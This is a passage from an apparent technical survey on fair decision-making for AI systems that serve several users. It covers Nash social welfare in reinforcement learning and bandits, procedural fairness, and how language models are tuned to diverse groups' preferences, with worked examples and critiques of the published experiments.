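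An agent that keeps totals also needs a rule for newcomers. Suppose Ana and Ben have taken turns for a year and each has received 260. Then Cara moves in, with a total of 0 and a favourite dessert that is worth 10 to her and nothing to the others. An assistant that always chooses whatever most increases the product of the totals would buy Cara's dessert for 26 weeks in a row. The household could avoid this by resetting everyone's total when someone joins, or by starting Cara at the same total as the others. Either way, the users have to decide what they owe one another for the past, because maximizing the product doesn't settle that question.

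### Why the best policy is hard to find

Even an agent with a perfect memory may be unable to compute the best policy in a reasonable time. Fan and colleagues prove that a fast method for finding that policy would also give a fast method for finding the best allocation of indivisible goods, a problem known to be hard.

Suppose four siblings inherit 20 pieces of furniture, and an agent must divide them. Each piece can be modelled as a state that the agent visits once, in any fixed order. In each state the agent has four actions, one for giving the piece to each sibling, and the sibling who receives it gets a reward equal to the value they place on it. After the last piece, each sibling's total reward is the value of their share. A policy that maximises the Nash social welfare of these totals therefore gives the division with the largest product of the siblings' share values.

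There are about 1.1 trillion ways to divide 20 pieces among four people, and no known shortcut works in every case. The computer scientist Euiwoong Lee proved in 2017 that the problem of dividing goods is **APX-hard**. This means that for some factor greater than 1, even guaranteeing a result within that factor of the best is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Finding policies is therefore APX-hard too. Nothing in the furniture example is random or unknown, so the difficulty comes entirely from the objective.

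This worst-case result rules out a fast method that works for every number of users and every set of rewards, but some cases are still manageable. The program that Caragiannis and colleagues wrote for Spliddit, for instance, handles large divisions quickly, and a household assistant with two users and small whole-number ratings can keep the running totals in its state.

The product of expected rewards is much easier to maximise. Suppose the agent may give each piece of furniture to each sibling with some probability. A sibling's expected utility is then a sum of probabilities times values, and the sum of the logarithms of these utilities has no local maximum below the global one, so a program can reach the maximum through repeated small improvements. Fan and colleagues credit Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2022) with an efficient method of this kind for policies. However, this objective makes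 the siblings' prospects fair, not necessarily the results. If two people want one piano, each has a probability of one half of getting it, and a coin toss decides who does. A designer who insists on fair results needs more computation.

### Welfare Q-Learning

Since no fast method can always find the best policy, Fan and colleagues proposed one in 2023 that looks for a good policy. Their Welfare Q-Learning adapts a standard algorithm, Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Each entry estimates the reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and then acts well. In the new version an entry is a vector, with one number per user. Let W be the welfare function and R the vector of rewards that the users have received so far. At each step the agent does the following:

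1. Choose the action with the highest W(R + γᶜQ(s, a)), where c is the number of steps taken so far. Now and then, choose at random instead, to try out other actions.
2. Observe the reward vector r and the next state s′.
3. Find the action a* whose entry in s′ has the highest welfare by itself, ignoring R.
4. Move the entry Q(s, a) a small part of the way towards r + γQ(s′, a*).
5. Add γᶜr to R.

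The table has to hold vectors because the welfare of a total isn't the sum of its parts' welfare. For example, the tart and the cake each have a welfare of 0 alone, but 10 together.

Unlike the first step, the third does not take the past into account, so a settled entry describes what the users would receive if the agent took that action and then followed the table without any memory. The agent can achieve that future, but it may not be the best one.

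The problem appears with just two weeks of dessert, even without discounting and with each week treated as a separate state. In the second week, ice cream has the entry with the highest welfare, so the entries for the first week include the values of ice cream in the second, whatever the assistant buys first. They are (14, 4) for the tart, (4, 14) for the cake and (8, 8) for the ice cream. Ice cream has the largest product, so the assistant buys it in the first week and again in the second. This gives a welfare of 8, the same as the best stationary policy, whereas taking turns would have given 10.

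Fan and colleagues also present a proof that the entries always converge, which relies on the claim that an update brings any two tables closer together. This claim fails when two actions have nearly equal welfare. If one action is worth about (10, 1) and another about (1, 10), a tiny change in either entry can switch which action the agent chooses. The vector it carries back to the previous state then changes by about 9 for each user.

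The theorem itself fails for a household that visits the same shop forever with γ = 0.9. If the table is computed on the assumption that the household buys ice cream from next week on, the entry for buying the tart now is (46, 36) and the entry for ice cream is (40, 40). The tart has the larger product, which contradicts the assumption. If the table is computed assuming the tart from next week on, the entry for the tart is (100, 0) and the entry for the cake is (90, 10), so the cake has the larger product. Assuming the cake makes the tart the better choice in the same way. No table for this household is consistent with the choices it implies, though the entries may fluctuate around a compromise.

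### A taxi and a treasure hunt

The algorithm did well in both of the simulations on which Fan and colleagues tried it. In the first, a taxi on a grid served several routes, each with an unlimited supply of passengers, and could carry one passenger at a time. Each route counted as a user and received 30 whenever the taxi delivered one of its passengers. An illegal pick-up or drop-off cost every route 10. An episode lasted 10,000 steps, and the results are averages over 50 runs. There were three rivals:

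- a weighted sum, with the weights that gave the highest Nash social welfare in a search
- a stationary policy that used the table from Welfare Q-Learning but ignored past rewards
- a mixture that served one route as well as possible for a fixed time, then switched to the next

Welfare Q-Learning reached the highest Nash social welfare and the second-highest total. The weighted sum, which always neglected some route, had the highest total and the lowest Nash social welfare. The stationary policy, which has no memory, did worse than Welfare Q-Learning on both measures. Under such a policy, the taxi can be fair only by driving one long loop through all the routes, whereas a taxi that keeps count can serve one route several times before it moves on.

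The mixture came close to Welfare Q-Learning, and it only needs to keep track of time. But the researchers had to search for the best switching interval, which was 227 steps. A fixed schedule works well here because the taxi can help only one route at a time.

The second simulation was less suited to a timetable. An agent on a five-by-five grid collected gold, gems and swords, which appeared and disappeared at random. The three kinds of treasure stood in for users, so the simulation tested balance between them rather than fairness to people. An agent following a timetable would walk past a sword on the next square if it was scheduled to collect gold. The mixture's total was the closest to that of Welfare Q-Learning, but its Nash social welfare was clearly lower. The agent that used a weighted sum largely ignored one kind of treasure.

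Fan and colleagues then changed the units. At first every item was worth 10, and the agent that maximised the weighted sum neglected swords. When they raised the value of a sword to 50, that agent collected swords and ignored gems. The agent that maximised Nash social welfare collected about the same mix both times. This follows from the algebra, apart from a small effect of the constant that the program adds before taking logarithms. In practice, an engineer's choice of units has little effect on what this agent collects.

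These environments were small enough for a table to hold every state, and learning the table took longer as the number of users grew. The paper left open whether that slowdown is unavoidable, how close an efficient algorithm can get to the best policy, and how to replace the table with a neural network.

A designer may not know which member of the power-mean family to use. Kim and colleagues address this with an algorithm that produces a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p up to 1. The shop that offered (1, 12), (3, 6) and (4, 4) shows why a few policies can be enough. An assistant that kept only the first and last of these desserts would have one that scored within 7% of the best, whatever the value of p. The household would still have to choose, but between two concrete plans instead of values of an exponent.

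### Learning what users like by trial and error

An assistant for real people has to learn their tastes while it serves them, unlike a simulated taxi, which can train for as long as needed. The standard model of this is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round, an agent picks one of K options, called arms, and sees only how well that option turned out.

Hossain, Micha and Shah (2021), in *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, extended the model to several users who get different rewards from the same option. Often no single option is fair to everyone, so the agent learns a probability of choosing each one. The score for a round is the product of the users' expected rewards. Flipping a coin to choose between the tart and the cake therefore counts as fair in every round, and the agent needs to remember only what it has learned about people's tastes, not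 what each person has received.

Researchers judge such an agent by its **regret**, the total welfare it loses because it had to learn. They calculate it by subtracting the agent's score over T rounds from the score of an agent that knew all the averages from the start. If regret grows in proportion to √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Over a million rounds, for example, total regret would be on the order of 1,000, or 0.001 per round. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent keeps making mistakes that reduce welfare, and the average loss per round does not shrink.

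Hossain and colleagues' best algorithm had regret of order √T, but it needed a lot of computation. Jones, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*, achieved regret of the same order with an efficient algorithm. In their simulations, the older algorithm sometimes did better in the first 10,000 rounds when there were few users and options, but the new one did better from about 25,000 rounds on. A household choosing one dessert a week would take 192 years to reach 10,000 rounds, so guarantees of this kind hardly matter to it, though they do matter to services that make many decisions a day.

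The same policy maximizes both the product of users' expected rewards and its root, the geometric mean, but the choice between them greatly affects regret. If the best policy gives each of ten users an expected reward of 0.5, the product is about 0.001. Regret in a round cannot exceed that when it is measured by the product, so an agent could treat everyone terribly and still have low regret. If one user's expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the product falls by 0.0002, while the geometric mean falls by 0.011.

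Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024) measured regret with the geometric mean in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*. With N users, their algorithm has regret of order T^((N−1)/N) over T rounds, and they proved that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly with T. The order is √T for two users and T^0.9 for ten, which is only slightly better than the linear regret of an algorithm that never learns.

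In the hardest case, all users but one get the maximum reward of 1 from every option. The last user gets nothing from any option except one, which gives an average reward of K/T, where K is the number of options and T the number of rounds. With ten users, ten options and a million rounds, that is 0.00001 per round, too little for the agent to find the right option in time, so it can do no better than choose evenly among the options. Welfare is the tenth root of the last user's expected reward, so it is 0.251 per round instead of the 0.316 from always choosing the right option, and the regret is about 65,000. Yet the last user has lost only about 9 units of reward over the million rounds. The bound is correct, but the regret is large mainly because the geometric mean is steep near zero.

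Zhang and colleagues also studied rewards that can change arbitrarily from round to round, and proved that no algorithm can make the regret per round shrink to zero in this setting. In their example, one user is pleased by the first option 40% of the time and by the second option 50% of the time, while another user is always satisfied. The best mixture depends on how often both options would have pleased the first user in the same round, which the agent can't observe because it tries only one option at a time. If the agent also learns how the other option would have turned out, total regret over T rounds falls to order √T, whatever the number of users. An assistant could get some of this information by asking people about the desserts it didn't buy.

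### Who bears the cost of learning

In many services each round affects a different person, so nobody can be compensated later. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) studies Nash regret, which takes the geometric mean over rounds instead of over users. In a clinical trial, it compares the average benefit of the best treatment with the geometric mean of successive patients' expected benefits. If one patient's treatment had an expected benefit of zero, the geometric mean would be zero, however well everybody else did.

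An ordinary learning algorithm may well give early patients such treatments to gather information. Sarkar and colleagues' method begins with a cautious phase. In about half of the rounds, it tries the most informative treatments. In the rest, it draws from a mixture whose expected benefit is at least 1/(d + 1) of the best treatment's, where d is the number of features that describe a treatment. Once the data show that some treatment is good enough, the method switches to a standard algorithm. Over T rounds, the loss per round is of order d/√T, which is optimal apart from logarithmic factors, so protecting the early patients doesn't slow learning by much in the long run.

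### When users can only compare

People often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to rate each one. In a dueling bandit, the agent picks two options per round and sees only which one each user prefers. In *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026) turn such comparisons into utilities. They assume that each user has a favourite, called a Condorcet winner, that beats every other option more than half the time. An option's utility for a user is twice the probability that the user prefers it to that favourite. The favourite scores 1, and an option preferred to the favourite 30% of the time scores 0.6.

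This provides a unit and a zero for every user, but the score measures how consistently a user prefers one option to another, not how strongly. If Ben always prefers the cake to a brownie, even if only slightly, the brownie scores 0 for him, the same as a dessert he can't stand.

Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that every algorithm has, in some case, regret of at least order T^(2/3) over T rounds. To learn how good an option is for Ben, the agent has to compare it with his favourite, which may be worthless to everyone else. Detecting a difference of ε in a probability takes about 1/ε² comparisons, each of which loses a large part of a round's welfare. Failing to detect it loses about ε in every round, or εT in total. The two losses are equal when ε is about T^(−1/3), and each is then about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the agent would make about 10,000 of these comparisons. The paper's two algorithms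 match this rate apart from logarithmic factors.

Ahmed and Ghasemi call the bound the first to quantify the cost of fairness in this setting. But the difficulty seems to come from having to learn through comparisons with favourites, rather than from fairness. An agent that maximised the plain sum would also have to choose Ben's favourite, to everyone else's detriment, to learn how other options compare. Ahmed and Ghasemi themselves conjecture that the bound extends to all power means up to p = 1, including the ordinary average.

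*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (Wang and Xu, 2026) studies learners that make their own choices and share information over an unreliable network. Its method for Nash social welfare has regret of order T^(3/4), compared with √T for its method for efficiency alone. Wang and Xu attribute the gap to fairness. But both figures are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so a better algorithm might narrow the gap. Wang and Xu also measure regret differently for the two methods.

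The next table shows how much regret grows under each bound if the agent runs for 100 times as many rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Source and objective | Order of regret | Growth over 100 times as many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, product | √T | 10 times |
| Ahmed and Ghasemi, product, comparisons only | T^(2/3) | 22 times |
| Wang and Xu, product, separate learners | T^(3/4) | 32 times |
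| Zhang and colleagues, geometric mean, ten users | T^0.9 | 63 times |

Simulations give a more direct idea of how much utility users lose to fairness. Ahmed and Ghasemi generated random preferences for ten users over ten options and ran each method 30 times. The table gives total utilities at the end. For the sum, the figures come from whichever of two algorithms did better on that measure.

| Method | Worst-off user | Average user |
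|---|---|---|
| Maximise the product, after a fixed learning phase | 70,546 | 110,179 |
| Maximise the sum | 47,101 | 113,473 |
| Follow a random user's favourite each round | 73,568 | 100,076 |

Compared with the sum, the product gave the average user about 3% less and the worst-off user about 50% more. Ahmed and Ghasemi also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, sorting the people into five or ten groups with similar tastes. The methods based on the product again had the lowest regret. They also did best for the worst-off group when there were five groups, but with ten, following a random group's favourite did slightly better for that group. Using the product sacrificed little in these tests, though random preferences leave more room for compromise than a bitter conflict would.

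### An equal say instead of equal outcomes

Some researchers think that following a random user's favourite, a baseline in that experiment, comes closer to what fairness requires. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that people care about having a say as well as results. They cite a woman who left traffic court angry because nobody had listened to her evidence, even though the judge had dismissed her case.

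Caiata and colleagues base fairness on each user's **decision share**, the probability that the agent picks one of that user's favourite options. A policy is procedurally fair if its probability can be split into n equal parts, one per user, with each part assigned only to that user's favourites. When everybody has a single favourite, this amounts to picking a user at random and doing what that user likes best. When people have several favourites that overlap, the agent maximises the product of the decision shares, which applies the Nash rule to influence instead of utility. They prove that the resulting policy is always procedurally fair.

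The usual Nash rule can leave someone without any influence. Suppose option 1 is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and option 2 is worth 0.99 to Ana and 1 to Ben. The agent maximizes the product of expected utilities by always picking option 2, so Ana never gets her favourite. Caiata and colleagues compare this to a child who always gets the second-best seat in the car while a sibling alternates between the best and the worst.

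Under the procedural rule, the agent picks each option half the time. Ana's expected utility rises from 0.99 to 0.995, and Ben's falls from 1 to 0.5. Anyone who cares about results will find this trade absurd. Caiata and colleagues reply that the loss isn't a defect, because representation is valuable in itself. That reply is harder to accept when everyone loses. If the ice cream were worth 9 to both Ana and Ben, an agent following the procedural rule would still never buy it, because it is nobody's favourite, and each of them would have an expected utility of 5 instead of 9. The woman in traffic court also wanted the judge to hear her, which is different from getting her way a fixed fraction of the time.

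In 7,776 simulated cases, procedurally fair policies achieved on average 97% of the highest possible total utility. Nash policies, which maximise the product of utilities, achieved nearly 100% but scored 0.82 on the paper's measure of equal say, where 1 is perfect. In an online study, 50 people ranked four options. On those rankings, the procedural policy reached 90% of the highest total and scored 1 for equal say, while the Nash policy reached 99% and scored 0.76. In Ahmed and Ghasemi's simulation, following a random user's favourite gave the average user 9% less than maximising the product did, but gave the worst-off user 4% more.

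The procedural rule has the practical advantage of needing only each user's favourite, not a common unit or a zero point. An agent can learn a user's favourite fairly quickly if it is clearly better than the other options. If every user has a single favourite, nobody can gain by naming a different one.

Its worst results can also be avoided by letting users trade their influence, though Caiata and colleagues reject this. If Ana and Ben may give up their shares by agreement, the random choice is what they get when they don't agree. Each expects 5 from the random choice, so an ice cream worth 9 to each gives both a gain of 4. The Nash rule, with its zero point at the random choice, then selects the ice cream, and neither of them has lost their say.

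## Language models tuned to the preferences of several people

In the simulated taxi service, changing the welfare function changed which passengers got a ride. The choice may matter less for language models, which can write many different answers to the same request. If one answer suits everybody, the sum, the product and maximin all select it. The few experiments that compare welfare functions on language models have mostly found small differences, or differences that the functions themselves don't explain.

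### What pooled comparisons lose

Developers usually fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons. Nobody chooses a welfare function, but the fitting procedure still determines whose preferences prevail when people disagree. For example, someone who supplies twice as many comparisons gets twice the weight.

The result isn't a plain sum of utilities either, as the lopsided example from Aouad and colleagues showed. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), giving slightly more weight to one person's judgement of one question could still raise total welfare after ordinary training. These effects average to zero over the training data, but each one would be zero if training had maximized the sum.

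A language model can also predict pooled figures exactly while misrepresenting every group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, where one chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the overall 50%.

Zhong and colleagues use a small example to show how pooling preferences affects a compromise answer. Half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C, and the other half ranks them C, B, A.

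| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¼ | ½ |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the standard model of noisy choices, members of group 1 prefer A to B about 62% of the time and members of group 2 about 38% of the time, so the pooled votes split evenly, as they do for the other two pairs. A single reward model therefore gives all three answers the same score, and random variation in the sample decides which one wins, however much data the developer collects. If the developer keeps the groups apart and learns a reward for each, the product and maximin both select B.

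The equal-weight sum ranks A, B and C equally even with perfect knowledge of both groups, so in this case pooling loses nothing that a utilitarian wanted. A coin toss between A and C gives each group an expected utility of ½, the same as B. The compromise, B, is the single best option only if the agent may not randomise or if fairness must hold after the toss.

The value of B determines whether the choice of rule matters. If B is worth 0.6 to each group, it beats A and C in about 52% of pooled comparisons, and every rule selects it. If B is worth 0.4, A and C each beat it by the same narrow margin, and the sum also ranks them above B, but the product and maximin still select B.

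### Separate rewards and cautious estimates

In its current version, the method that Zhong and colleagues propose learns from comparisons labelled by party, where a party is a person or a group with lasting preferences. It has three steps:

1. Estimate a separate reward function for each party. The method describes each answer by d features and assumes that all parties' tastes are mixtures of the same r basic tastes, with r much smaller than d. Comparisons from one party then help to estimate the others' rewards.
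2. For each party, keep every reward function that fits its comparisons reasonably well.
3. Score each policy by the lowest welfare it would have under any of these functions, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The caution in the third step guards against policies that look excellent only because the data say little about them.

With M parties and n comparisons from each, the chosen policy's Nash social welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

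C × √((r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C is large when the data hardly cover the answers that the best policy would give. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The term with d shrinks as parties are added, because every party's comparisons help in learning the basic tastes. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of C√(r/n), so their bound might be improved by a factor of at most roughly √r.

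The same bound holds for the sum and for maximin, so a developer using this method can choose a rule on ethical grounds without worrying that it will require much more data than the others.

In Zhang and colleagues' bandit results, by contrast, learning was extremely slow because the geometric mean is steep near zero. Zhong and colleagues avoid that region by adding a constant to every reward, but this can also change which answer wins. When the compromise, B, is worth 0.4 to each group, it no longer has the highest product if the constant is above 0.8.

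The guarantees also assume that the developer knows which party each comparison comes from, and that the parties' tastes differ enough to reveal all r basic tastes. Rewards must be linear in the features, and every party must answer honestly, although a party can gain by lying. The method gives every party equal weight and considers only deterministic policies.

Zhong and colleagues tested training for Nash social welfare in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, three situations and nine possible actions in each. Half of the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. Pooled reward models stayed well short of the best Nash social welfare however much data they had, even when each party had the same total weight. The policy trained for Nash social welfare also achieved higher average and minimum utility across the parties than the pooled one. But they did not use the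 same separate rewards to train a policy for the average or the minimum, so the advantage may come mostly from learning each party's rewards separately, not from maximizing the product of utilities. The test of MaxMin-RLHF had the same weakness.

### Nash Learning from Human Feedback

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes Nash Learning from Human Feedback, a training method, as a game between two policies. Each policy generates an answer to the same question, and its score is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other one, minus a penalty for straying from the original language model. The goal of training is to find the equilibrium of this game, a policy that no other policy can beat. Unlike Nash social welfare, this method does not multiply people's utilities.

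The method uses pooled preferences, so it also fails on the example with A, B and C. Every pair of answers splits the population evenly, so no policy has an advantage and the penalty keeps the language model unchanged. An equilibrium of this kind follows the majority. If group 1 made up 60% of the population and there were no penalty, the equilibrium would be to answer A every time, which leaves group 2 with nothing. Zhong and colleagues propose a similar game for people whose preferences form cycles, but they average over the parties first so that each counts equally.

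### Consensus statements and a null result

Researchers at DeepMind tested the welfare functions with human judges in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). They built a system that writes a statement for a group of people who disagree. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 groups, who wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The participants then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

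The system used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on statements that participants had rated as well written. They also trained a reward model to predict how far a person with a given opinion would agree with a given statement. For each new group, the system worked as follows:

1. Chinchilla read the question and the group's opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
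2. The reward model predicted each member's agreement with each candidate.
3. A welfare function combined the predictions, and the system showed the group the candidate with the highest score.

When the system used the equal-weight average as its welfare function, participants preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group about 65% of the time. On questions that divided a group, one of its statements received at least mild agreement from every member in 40.8% of cases, compared with 31.9% when the system skipped the selection step.

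In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues selected statements by the average, the product and the minimum, and then calculated all three scores from the participants' actual ratings. If the rule mattered, the statements selected by each rule should have done best on that rule's own score, but none did. In the only comparison that differed reliably from chance, statements selected by the average had higher minimum ratings than statements selected by the minimum, the opposite of the expected result.

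They suggest in an appendix that selecting by the average already raises the lowest rating, so all three rules favour much the same statements. The main experiments fit this explanation, since the system that used the average also achieved higher minimum agreement than the other systems.

The design left little room for the choice of welfare function to affect the results. The function could only select among 16 statements from the same language model, and about half of the questions in the main evaluation had not divided the group. The selection also relied on predicted agreement. Errors in these predictions may affect maximin most, because a single wrong prediction can change its choice.

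The rating scale also matters, because the product penalizes low ratings less when the scale starts at 1 than when it starts at 0. Suppose four people rate one statement (7, 7, 7, 2) and another (5, 5, 5, 5). The first has the higher sum, 23 against 20, and the higher product, 686 against 625, although one person disagrees with it. If "strongly disagree" counted as 0 instead of 1, and every other rating also dropped by one, the products would be 216 and 256, and the second statement would win.

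The null result is therefore good evidence that the choice of rule matters little when a system picks among a few sensible compromises, but weak evidence about groups whose members want incompatible things.

### Training on the answers of many countries

*APPA* compares rules during training. Its groups are countries in one dataset and sections of the American public in another. For each survey question, a language model makes one prediction for everybody of how people would divide among the possible answers. Each group's reward, between 0 and 1, measures how close that prediction comes to its own members' views. Another model estimates these views, because many groups never answered many of the questions.

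The paper tests three ways of combining the groups' rewards into one: the average, the minimum, and the method the paper is named after, which bases each group's weight on a running average of its past rewards. With this method, a group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The Nash rule would favor the worse-off group much less, giving a group at 0.8 only 1.125 times the weight of a group at 0.9. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the paper's method switches to the plain average.

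The table shows results for the dataset of countries. The first number in each cell is the average score over all countries, and the second is the score of the worst-served country.

| Rule used in training | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.726 / 0.706 |
| Minimum | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.810 / 0.786 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.861 / 0.843 | 0.848 / 0.834 | 0.824 / 0.809 |

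The two larger language models performed almost the same whether they were trained on the average or the minimum. Adaptive weights did better on both scores. But a rule that maximises the average should produce the highest average, so the adaptive weights probably scored higher there because training went more smoothly, not because their objective was better.

The minimum's poor results have a similar explanation. Training with this rule uses the worst-served country on each question separately, and that may be a different country every time. The evaluation first averages each country's scores over all questions and then takes the lowest average. The adaptive weights track each country's average, so they come closer to what the evaluation measures.

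When the language models had to rank the answers instead of predicting shares, the rules' results differed more. After training on the average, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.526 on average and 0.417 for the worst-served country. Training on the minimum raised the worst-served country's score slightly, to 0.431, but lowered the average much more, to 0.451, as critics of maximin would expect. Adaptive weights again beat both, with an average of 0.536 and a score of 0.487 for the worst-served country. But when Qwen3-0.6B predicted shares on the American data, its average was higher after training on the minimum (0.823) than with adaptive weights (0.780).

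An earlier study with a similar design, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), also tested giving each answer the score from the group that liked it most. This could raise the average score at the expense of marginalised groups, whose scores collapsed, which shows that an extreme enough rule does change what a language model learns.

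### Whose feedback to collect

Human feedback is expensive, so developers often use a language model to predict how each person would choose, but the predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a welfare function to decide which predictions to replace with real answers.

Here a person's utility is the accuracy of the training data about them: 1 minus the average squared error of the guesses that remain. At each step, the method asks for the answer that would raise total welfare most. To a first approximation, this is the answer with the largest product of three quantities:

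- how wrong the current guess probably is
- the person's fixed weight, which a developer can raise for a chosen group
- (the person's utility + 0.5)^(p−1), where p is the parameter of the power means

At p = 1 the last factor is always 1. For lower p it favours people about whom the data are still poor.

The tests used simulated people with written profiles, and the method could request 20% of the real answers. In the collection of African profiles, the average accuracy score was 81.9 out of 100 with guesses alone, 85.5 with random requests and 90.4 with the new method at p = 1. Lowering p to −5, with equal weights, raised the score of the worst-represented tenth of people by at most 0.3 points in any of the four main collections. At p = 1, doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the people raised that group's score by 9 to 10 points.

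Ding and colleagues then trained a language model on the resulting data and tested how well it predicted people's preferences. In the two collections where they tried four combinations of p and weights, each score for people seen in training varied by at most 0.13 points. The choice among these welfare functions mattered less than finding the bad guesses, since the new method led random requests by at least 0.37 points.

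One reason is that people's utilities were similar. With guesses alone, the worst-represented tenth of the African profiles averaged about 0.77, compared with 0.82 for everyone. At p = −5, a person at 0.77 starts with about 25% more weight than a person at 0.82. Under the logarithm (p = 0), the difference would be only 4%.

These people also don't compete over what the language model writes, because it reads each person's profile and can give each a different answer. They compete only for a share of the budget. Giving each person a different answer is a good way to avoid conflict, but it isn't possible when people must share one result, such as a dessert made for a whole household.

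### Training on the product itself

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model to maximise the product of its users' utilities. Several come close:

- Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, derive a way of generating text at random from the distribution over statements that has the highest Nash social welfare. They prove that no subgroup could use its proportional share of the probability to make all its members better off. But their experiment concerns a different method, which searches for a single statement with the highest minimum.
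- *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a training method with weights from Nash bargaining. At each update, an objective's weight is about 1 divided by the improvement that the update brings it. The bargainers are objectives, not users, and the method balances the gains from one update, which needn't balance the final results.
- *Projection Optimization* (2025) presents a general method for training on power means of several groups' rewards.
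- *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses the geometric mean of users' satisfaction to score results. Its method had the highest geometric mean in all 16 settings and the highest minimum in 15 of them, so the two measures almost never disagreed about the winner.

Whether an experiment tests the Nash product also depends on how it defines utility. In the standard model of noisy choices, people choose answer A over answer B with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the rewards. Maximizing the sum of rewards is utilitarian if utility is the reward itself, but if utility is e raised to the reward, it also maximizes the product of utilities. In that case, some developers may already be following the Nash rule without intending to. A useful experiment would have to define utility, including its zero, before comparing the rules.

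The choice between maximizing the sum of users' utilities and maximizing their product should matter most when everyone shares the same text, such as a group's travel plan or a club's rules, and each side values the best compromise less than half as much as its own favourite. The product and maximin choose differently only if some users are also harder to please than others, as in the earlier example of the shop whose desserts were worth (1, 12), (3, 6) and (4, 4) to the two users. The sum is highest for the first dessert, the product for the second and the minimum for the third.

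Researchers could begin by letting real groups rate every candidate answer and counting how often the rules select different answers. Suppose the rules select equally good answers to nine questions out of ten, and groups prefer the Nash product's choice 70% of the time on the tenth. The Nash product would then win 52% of all comparisons, and a study would need about 2,400 comparisons for a 95% confidence interval around that figure to exclude an even split. A smaller study that mixed all the questions together would probably report another null result.

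The researchers could train three copies of one language model on the questions where the rules disagree, one to maximize the sum of people's rewards, one the product and one the minimum. All three would use the same separate reward models and the same limit on how far a copy may move from the original. A fourth copy, trained on pooled comparisons, would show how much of any improvement comes from the separate rewards. New groups would then rate the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. If the rule matters, each of the first three copies should do best on its own measure, and the copy trained on the product should leave fewer people with scores near zero than the one trained on the sum.

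Training on the product wouldn't require new components, because *APPA* already keeps a running average of each group's rewards. Dividing each group's reward by that average would approximate the Nash rule. The paper's survey questions would be a poor test, though, because with Gemma-2-2B and the scores reached by training on the average, the worst-served country would get only about 3% more weight than a country with an average score.

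## What people call a fair compromise and how language models divide

Bakker and colleagues found almost no difference between the rules when human judges rated consensus statements, but the rules mostly favored the same statements. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) instead asked people in the United States to choose between options that the sum and the product rank differently.

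### Three proposals for three groups

Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. They had to pick the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals reduced the average cost of a medical visit, and two of them compared as follows:

| Savings for each group, in dollars | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
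| 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The remaining proposal scored lower than these two under both rules. Other versions used the same kind of numbers for days of waiting, minutes of travel or extra years of life.

Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart, a three-dimensional chart, or both. In the bar chart, the area of a proposal's bars matches its sum, and in the three-dimensional chart, the volume of a box matches its product. The first four columns below cover 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagree, with 216 choices per row. The last column covers scenarios in which the rules agree.

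| Visual aid | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the remaining one | Followed both rules where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 37 | 63 | 56 of 132 |
| Bar chart | 165 | 26 | 25 | 97 of 132 |
| Volume chart | 145 | 38 | 33 | 85 of 132 |
| Both charts | 158 | 24 | 34 | 100 of 132 |

People favored the product by a wide margin in every row. Support was strongest among those who saw only the bar chart, even though that chart displays the sum, perhaps because the bar for a group that saves one dollar is barely visible. The answers given without charts are noisy. Where the rules agreed, only 42% of those answers matched them, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

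### A taste for the product or for equality

These counts can't show that people multiply outcomes, or even approximate doing so. With three equal groups and outcomes of 1, 51 or 101, the sum and the product can disagree outright only when the sum favours 1, 101 and 101, in some order, and the product favours 51 for everyone. A participant who likes equal shares or follows maximin would make the same choice as one who likes large products.

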